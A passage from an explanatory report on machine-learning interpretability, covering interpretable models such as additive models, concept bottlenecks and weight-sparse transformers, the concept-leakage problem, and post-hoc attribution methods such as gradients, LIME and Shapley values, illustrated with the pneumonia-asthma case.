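# Interpretable Models, Explanations and Their Evaluation: How the Three Parts of Interpretability Research Relate

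## Three kinds of interpretability research

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a machine-learning model does. Such a model is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers a computer has fitted to examples. A neural network, which is built from layers of simple connected units, can have billions of these numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers have responded in three ways. Some build models that a person can follow. Others compute explanations of finished models that nobody can follow. A third group tests whether explanations are true of the model and whether they help people.

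### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a large multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules, and one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

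In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well. If a hospital sent asthmatics home based on a model trained on these records, they would lose the treatment that kept them alive.

The project's members chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew how to repair the asthma problem, for instance by dropping asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned other misleading patterns that did not appear in the rules. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had certainly learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had found it.

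Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's probability of death and $b$ is a baseline score. Each $f_j$ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a risk score, and each $f_{jk}$ does the same for a pair of features. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, the scale on which the scores add up. The learning algorithm fits each curve to the data, but it cannot combine more than two features in one term. This restriction makes the model readable, because a person can print all 56 terms as 46 single-feature graphs and 10 heat maps, one for each pair that the algorithm kept. A patient whose scores and baseline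 sum to −2.2 has a risk of about 10 per cent, close to the average in these data, and one more point raises that risk to about 23 per cent.

The asthma term was negative, so the new model had learned the old pattern, but this time anyone who looked through the graphs could see it. They could also fix it by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, suggest another remedy: add a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, and retrain. The new feature would probably account for the effect of the better care and leave asthma with a positive score.

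The graphs also revealed unexpected problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma, and nobody on the 1990s project had recognised either effect. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and inspection showed that the dataset had no rates between 40 and 120 because normal rates were entered as 0. Using a model that could be graphed did not sacrifice much accuracy. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression on the same data by about 0.02.

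### The same pattern inside a black box

If the hospital had kept a neural network, the asthma pattern would be somewhere in the network's weights, and someone would have to recover it by computation. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a common technique that shuffles one feature's values among the test patients and records how far accuracy falls. A large fall for asthma would show that the network relies on asthma, but not whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a doctor who expects asthma to matter would see nothing wrong. A more informative test would be to change the asthma entry to "no" in one asthmatic patient's record and compare the two predictions. If the predicted risk went up, this would show that the network wrongly treats asthma as lowering that patient's risk.

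Another approach fits a second, simpler model to the network's predictions and interprets that model instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses models that predict re-arrest to illustrate how this can mislead. Most of these models use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race, a simpler model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and anyone who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the original model explicitly used race. The same mistake is possible with the pneumonia data, which include wheezing. A simpler model could attribute a drop in risk to wheezing when the network actually bases it on asthma.

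So an evaluator has to check whether the recovered account is true of the network, and then whether a doctor could act on it. Whether an account can be acted on depends on who is using it. In the pneumonia case, the graphs served people who could edit the model. An admitting doctor with one patient's score cannot edit the model, and would need to know that intensive care explains the pattern before overruling the score with any confidence. Caruana and colleagues report no trial with doctors, so their case is good evidence that readable terms help researchers find faults, but it offers hardly any evidence about how those terms would affect decisions on a ward.

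Readers can also mistake a true account of the model for a true account of the disease. The asthma graph describes the model exactly but is wrong about asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of their graphs causally, because adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of other features correlated with it.

| Activity | Product | Measure of success | Typical failure |
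|---|---|---|---|
| Building interpretable models | A model with parts that people can read, such as the asthma graph | Accuracy close to that of the best black-box model, with the parts still readable | The constraint costs accuracy, or the model grows too large to read |
| Explaining black-box models | An account of a finished model, such as scores for its inputs or a simpler stand-in | Agreement with what the model actually computes | A convincing account that is false of the model |
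| Evaluating explanations | A measurement of how true or how helpful an explanation is | The measurement tells true accounts from false ones, or predicts benefit in real work | The test rewards explanations that merely look right, or uses people and tasks unlike the real ones |

### Basic terms

An *interpretable model* is one whose makers constrain its structure, by design or through training, so that a person can follow a stated part of how it reaches its output. The definition requires only a stated part because few useful models let a person follow the whole process. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model simulatable if a person can work through its entire decision process in their head. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements that predicts stroke. Nobody could do that with the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but the model meets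 a weaker criterion proposed by Weld and Bansal, that a person can predict how a change to one feature would change the output. Size still limits what a person can inspect, because the number of feature pairs can grow with the square of the number of features. A second model that Caruana and colleagues trained, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms.

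A *black-box model* is a model trained only for prediction, whose computation a person cannot follow directly. Rudin also applies the term to proprietary models, which may be simple but which outsiders cannot inspect. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account computed after training, for a model that was not trained to support it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves across its inputs, as the asthma graph does. A *local explanation* describes how the model reached one output. For example, the readmission model gave one patient a 93 per cent chance of returning within 30 days, and the two terms that contributed most were the patient's 40 total hospital visits (+0.31) and 19 inpatient stays in the past year (+0.30). An explanation that scores each input's contribution to the output, as this one does, is an *attribution*.

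Three further terms describe how good an explanation is. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes the way the model reaches its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is true. *Usefulness is* the measured improvement it brings to a specified person's or system's performance on a specified task.

Faithfulness and plausibility conflict for the asthma term in the pneumonia model. In a faithful explanation, asthma lowers the predicted risk, whereas in a plausible one it raises the risk, as doctors expect. An evaluator who graded explanations by their agreement with medical opinion would therefore pass the false one and fail the true one. Of 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Position*, all of whom had used explanation methods, 44 per cent had judged explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge,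 while 12 per cent had run a user study. The sample was small and self-selected. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that a correct explanation can be too coarse to give real insight, so faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness.

### An early attempt at common standards

Murdoch and colleagues sort interpretability methods into *model-based* methods, where the practitioner constrains the model before fitting it, and *post hoc* methods, where the practitioner analyses a model already fitted. They propose judging both kinds by the same three criteria. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness as defined above. *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

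The scheme helps locate errors, which can arise when the model approximates the world or when the explanation approximates the model. A simple additive model has a higher risk of the first kind of error, because its form may not fit the data, but very little risk of the second. A post-hoc method doesn't change predictive accuracy, so it can affect only descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Murdoch and colleagues add that, to count as progress, a new method should improve at least one of the criteria without unduly harming the others.

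Murdoch and colleagues apply the scheme to the pneumonia model. They say that all the asthmatic patients received aggressive care, whereas Caruana and colleagues write "usually". The case fits the scheme less well than it first appears. The model had high predictive accuracy because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Murdoch and colleagues ask practitioners to check accuracy for particular groups as well as on average, but checking the asthmatics separately would only have confirmed that few of them died. Descriptive accuracy was also high, since the graphs are the model. A reader noticed the fault because they knew some medicine.

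The framework covers that reader under relevancy, the loosest of its three criteria. Murdoch and colleagues concede that the field has no settled way to measure relevancy or descriptive accuracy, and that researchers often rely on a few hand-picked interpretations that seem "reasonable". They call this kind of evidence unfalsifiable. They think the best way to show relevancy is to solve a real problem with the method. Studies with human subjects are the next best, though these often use crowdsourced workers who know little about the topic. Even a demonstrated insight would not establish usefulness in the sense above, because a doctor can learn something from a graph without making better decisions.

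### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

"Interpretability" and "explainability" have no agreed meanings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability, arguing that a transparent mechanism can explain a model's outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The rest, including Du and colleagues, use the words interchangeably.

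People who work with explanation methods also disagree about what the terms mean. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from industry and universities who work on explaining language-processing models. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with the reasons for a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. The practitioners tended to use the terms more consistently than the academic researchers. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

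Rudin separates interpretable models from post-hoc explanations more strictly than most. She reserves "interpretable" for models with a constrained form, and would rather call most approximations of black-box models "summaries of predictions" than explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly use "explainable AI" (XAI) only for post-hoc methods. But when surveying the XAI literature, they had to include "interpretability" as a search term, because much post-hoc work goes by that name. The best-known example of such work is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained networks.

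This report uses *interpretability research* for the whole field, including all three activities, and *interpretable* only for models that fit the definition above. An account of any other model is an *explanation*, even if its makers call it something else. Mechanistic interpretability therefore counts as post-hoc explanation when it examines a network that was not trained to be understood.

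## Models built to be understood

To train an ordinary model, a computer searches for the function that makes the smallest errors on the training examples. To train an interpretable model, it runs the same search under a restriction. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, build on earlier work by Rudin and colleagues, and the restricted search comes down to

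$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + C \cdot P(f)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on one of the $n$ examples, $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of functions the computer may choose from, and $P(f)$ is a penalty for functions that are hard to read. The number $C$ sets how much accuracy the model's makers will give up to avoid that penalty. They can narrow the family, for example by excluding any function that combines three features, or they can keep it wide and penalise complexity. The right restriction depends on the data, and one that suits a table of ages and diagnoses makes little sense for the pixels of an X-ray.

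### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case gives the prediction. The learning algorithm can use only a limited number of short conditions on named features, so a reader can find the exact rule behind any output. Later rules are harder to understand on their own because they cover only the cases that no earlier rule fits. If the first rule covers patients over 80, a fourth rule about low blood pressure applies only to patients aged 80 or younger. The list also doesn't show why the cutoff is 80, and two similar patients aged 80 and 81 can get very different predictions.

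An additive model, such as the pneumonia model, can change its prediction gradually. Without pairwise terms, its general form is

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $b$ is again the baseline, and $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the average outcome the model predicts for cases with features $x_1$ to $x_n$. The function $g$ converts that average to the scale of the scores, which was log odds in the pneumonia model.

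Each term takes one number and returns one number, so a single curve shows everything it can do. The curve is the same for every case, whatever the other features are. A pairwise term takes two numbers and needs a heat map. A three-way term would need a separate heat map for every value of the third feature, which is why designers usually stop at pairs. The curves are exact, but readers have to remember that the effect of a point on risk depends on the starting risk. The extra point that more than doubled a 10 per cent risk in the earlier example would raise a 50 per cent risk only to 73 per cent.

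If every $f_j$ is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear one. Curves can reveal patterns that a line would hide. Weld and Bansal point out that in the pneumonia model the risk from age is flat up to about 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops past 100. They guess that doctors treat patients less aggressively from the mid-eighties and more aggressively once they reach 100, but the graph can't confirm this. The learning method also affects the curves, since small decision trees pick up abrupt jumps that smoother methods tend to flatten.

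The curves can come from neural networks. Laub and colleagues give each insurance rating factor, and each chosen pair of factors, a separate small network and add up the outputs. A reader can't interpret a network's weights but can plot its output for every possible input. Laub and colleagues accept unreadable weights because their definition of an interpretable pricing model requires an exact account of each factor's effect, not an understanding of every parameter. They also limit the number of terms, keep the curves smooth, and can force a curve to move in only one direction. They report that the model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons, on both synthetic and real insurance data.

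On tables with a moderate number of meaningful features, additive models seem to lose little or no accuracy. With many terms, readers must decide which graphs to look at first, and Weld and Bansal say it isn't clear how to rank them. Terms could be ranked by how much the model's performance falls without them, or by their largest contribution to any training case. The two measures could easily disagree about a term that matters enormously to a handful of patients. For text, sound and images, where the features can number in the millions, Weld and Bansal say that existing interpretable models perform much worse than neural networks. The graphs would be of little use there anyway, since the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader.

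### Prototype networks

Designers of interpretable image models therefore restrict something larger than a pixel. In the usual design of a prototype network, the model learns a set of prototypes and its makers tie each one to a small patch of a real training photograph. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely each region matches each prototype, keeps the best match $s_j$ for prototype $j$, and computes a score for each class $k$:

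$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

This last step is additive, so a reader can see which patches counted towards "cardinal", how much each one counted, and which part of the new photograph each one matched. The training data need only class labels.

The matching itself stays opaque. The network compares its internal representations of the two patches, which may be close because of colour, texture, outline or a camera artefact. A reader who sees two similar wings side by side will naturally assume that the wing shape produced the match, and the display would not show if the real cause was the background.

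### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck removes some of this ambiguity by naming the intermediate quantities in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea in which a network first predicts concepts that experts use, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The paper's main example uses 36,369 knee X-rays. The label is a grade of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are radiologists' readings of features such as bone spurs, calcification and the narrowing of the joint space.

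The model has two parts. An image network $h$ turns the X-ray $x$ into ten predicted readings $\hat{c} = h(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns the readings into a grade $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. This requires two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted readings are from the radiologists', and the label loss $L_Y$ measures how far the predicted grade is from the true one. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of both over all the examples:

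$$\min_{f,h} \ \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(h(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(h_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more training favors matching the radiologists' readings of the concepts over improving the predicted grade. Koh and colleagues also tried two schemes that minimize the two losses separately. In *sequential* training, the image network learns the concepts first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs. In *independent* training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use.

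They compared all three with a standard network that ignores the concepts, using the X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matched each species to one kind of place during training, and shuffled the places for the test.

| Model | Knee grade error (root mean square) | Wrong bird species | Wrong species after backgrounds changed |
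|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential version matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. It lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but improved it when the backgrounds changed. The X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade. The training images also need concept labels, which the knee dataset already had but a new project would have to collect.

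The main attraction is that an expert can correct the model. If it predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees an artefact, she can overwrite that reading, and the label predictor recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted readings with the recorded ones, in a fixed order, and found that correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not include radiologists in the experiment, and they say that a claim about doctors working with the model would need more careful human studies.

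The effect of correction depended heavily on how the model was trained. The independent version gained the most when every concept was corrected. With a very small $\lambda$, correcting a knee model slightly increased its error. The joint bird model, the most accurate of the bird bottlenecks, did not benefit from correction either. A variant that passed probabilities to the label predictor did benefit, but it misidentified 22.4 per cent of the birds before any correction.

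A reader of the knee model can therefore see its ten predicted readings and test how changing any of them affects the grade. A standard image network predicts the readings from pixels, and that step remains opaque. The label predictor is also a small neural network, so even the way it combines the readings can't be read directly. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, which can be, correcting the readings worked less well, and they could not explain why.

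### Concept leakage

All of this assumes that the unit for bone spurs carries information about bone spurs and nothing else. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested that assumption on the same knee data by training models with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared these models with an "oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' reading of that concept. If the unit carries only its concept, the model should do no better than the oracle. But across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With the tenth concept alone, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten.

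The extra information must have passed through the one unit. A true reading takes only a few possible values, but the unit outputs a continuous number, and joint training rewards the network for using the spare precision to pass on anything that helps predict the grade. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

Margeloiu and colleagues thought that sequential and independent training gave the image network no incentive to leak, and they reported that those models performed about as well as the oracle. But in their results the sequential models matched or beat the oracle on every concept, by as much as 0.09, which leaves some doubt about leakage.

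Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward it. They took images of handwritten digits and removed every four and five. They then trained an image network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer was always no. They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The true concepts are useless for this task, so the second network's accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

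This works because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no. A nine might come out slightly more "four-like" than a zero, even though the answer for both is no. The probabilities therefore preserve part of the layout of the data. The output for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone separates odd from even digits with 86 per cent accuracy. Even concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues generated at random leaked in this way.

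A second experiment measured what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. Each example had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and its label was yes if at least two of them were yes. Suppose a model knows only two. In half of all cases they agree and settle the label, and in the other half the missing concept decides it. If you draw one positive and one negative example at random, both come from the undecided half a quarter of the time, and guessing then ranks them wrongly half the time. The best possible AUC is therefore

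$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly that. A jointly trained bottleneck with one unit for each of these two concepts reached 0.999. Each unit on its own also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit with no information about that concept would have scored 0.5.

Leakage undermines the explanations a bottleneck offers. In a leaking model, a high weight on "increased tremor" would not show that tremors are associated with Parkinson's disease in the data, because the unit might be encoding some other sign. In the three-concept experiment, one concept appeared more important to the label than it was.

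The remedies that Mahinpei and colleagues tried did not fully work. They added a spare unit to capture the missing concept, but it did so inconsistently and sometimes captured parts of the named concepts. Making the units statistically uncorrelated left other kinds of dependence between them. A hard concept bottleneck is stricter and rounds each concept prediction to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. This removes the extra precision, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

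Some newer designs instead give each concept a list of numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports the criticism that these *concept embedding models* may be even less interpretable than standard bottlenecks because they leave more room for leakage. The measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) fit that criticism. On how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model scored 0.098. On how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do, the scores were 0.012 and 0.024, respectively. These figures come from a single training run.

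A model can also score low on these measures by largely bypassing its concepts. In the same comparison, an energy-based design that does this, predicting the label from the image, scored close to zero on both. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that has the true concepts. By that measure, leakage in the digit experiment was 19 percentage points.

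*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that sorts animals without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. On the bird data, models that limit leakage lost the most accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when its concepts are corrected. It proposes to encourage benign leakage by also training the label predictor on fully corrected concepts.

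Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no bottleneck with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. That seems too strong. If the label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts account for its output, even when it is wrong. A leaking model may be more accurate, but its concepts are no longer guaranteed to account for its output.

Correction can also go wrong in a leaking model. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

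$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the average error after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ the average error before it. They study models with an extra channel that carries whatever the named concepts miss. Espinosa Zarlenga had suggested that leakage is benign if this channel holds all the remaining information about the label and each concept's own information stays in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, and in which correction still increases the error by an arbitrary amount. The label predictor has learned to read the concepts and the extra channel together, so changing the concepts while the channel stays fixed can move errors around instead of removing them.

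Their proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish that they are common. In their experiments, harm was greater when the list of concepts was less complete. Training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm of correcting everything but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few, and a user facing hundreds of concepts will check only a few. Verghese and colleagues report that penalizing the model whenever a further correction increases the error greatly reduced the problem without hurting accuracy.

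### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, also uses concept layers. Its developers report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) that it scores within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a different approach, which restricts the connections inside the network and needs no list of concepts.

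A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, while neurons combine what is already in one token's list. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so a neuron takes input from thousands of numbers in the list and often responds to several unrelated things.

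Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations, the values that the units pass on for a given input.

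To find out whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and the connections between them, that could still do the task well. The search learned an on-off switch for every unit and froze each switched-off unit at its average value over the training data, so that the unit no longer carried information about the input. They measured a circuit's size by the number of connections left.

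At the same level of general prediction error, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. When Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test, disabling only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

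A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the researchers used their explanation to find mistakes that nobody had looked for.

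These circuits still cover very little of what the models do. Gao and colleagues chose only three, because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day working through each by hand. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, some units still serve several concepts.

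The sparse models Gao and colleagues built need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, removing more weights shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

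Part of that gap comes from the training method, which leaves many neurons unused, and better methods might narrow it. Another part comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On one common chip, the circuits built for dense multiplication are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

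Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

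*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is a follow-up that studies single weights instead of circuits. It examines one of the sparse coding models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models have individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, since a missing connection does nothing. In a model where only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the zeros would make 99.9 per cent of the weights "interpretable", so the fraction of non-zero weights that have explanations is more informative.

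## Explanations made after training

Most models in use have neither printable curves nor named concepts, so explanations of them have to be worked out from the finished model. Ordinary training does nothing to make such explanations meaningful, so each method uses its own definition of what it means for an input to matter.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort the methods by the information they give a reader. Their running example is a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. If it mislabels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", one kind of explanation scores each word by how much it contributed to that label, another finds the training reviews that influenced it, and a third gives a similar review that the model would label the other way. Other methods describe the model as a whole, for instance by testing whether its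 internal values contain information about grammar.

Scoring the inputs is by far the most common approach. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents used it, and between them they named 16 techniques.

### Four ways to score an input

The oldest of these techniques for neural networks takes the *gradient*, which is how fast the output $f(x)$ rises as one input rises:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

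A large gradient means that a tiny change to the input would change the output a lot. It doesn't show how much the input contributed to the output. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, demonstrated the difference with simulated data that followed a known rule:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

In a network trained on 2,000 examples, the gradient for $X_1$ was close to 1 in every case, whether $X_1$ had pushed the output up or down. This is correct, because the output always rises by one when $X_1$ rises by one, but it doesn't show which way $X_1$ pushed the output in a given case.

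Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives something closer to a contribution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this product to score the tokens in a prompt, with each token's list of numbers as the input. The product implicitly compares the input with zero, and zero may be a strange point of comparison. In the simulated data $X_2$ averages 2, so a case with $X_2 = 2$ has a contribution of 2 compared with zero and no contribution compared with the average case. *Integrated gradients* makes the comparison explicit. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

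$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the whole difference between the two outputs.

A second approach removes an input and measures what happens. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the case with input $i$ replaced by its baseline value, the score is

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Replacing part of the input with a blank measures the effect of a change large enough for a person to care about, and it needs no access to the model's internals. For a language model, the user might blank out one token and record how much less likely the original reply becomes. But few models have a natural blank. A sentence with a gap in it or a photograph with a grey square may be out of distribution, and the model's response may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the missing information.

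*LIME*, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many inputs at once in different combinations. It generates altered copies $z$ of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple function $g$, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs:

$$\min_g \ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises a function with too many terms. The weights in $g$ become the scores, which describe the model's average behaviour in a neighbourhood of the case. The user chooses the neighbourhood's size.

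*Shapley values* come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set $S$, with the others replaced by baseline values. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

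where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The formula looks worse than it is. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time in random order. Each input gets credit for the change in output at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders.

Shapley values are appealing because no other rule has all four of these properties: the scores sum to the total change, interchangeable inputs score the same, an input that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. But the formula requires the output for every subset of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and the 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion.

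Practical versions, known collectively as SHAP, therefore take shortcuts. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does, but it weights the subsets so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every subset were included. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

### One prediction with several correct explanations

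These definitions can give different scores for the same prediction even when every score is computed exactly. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

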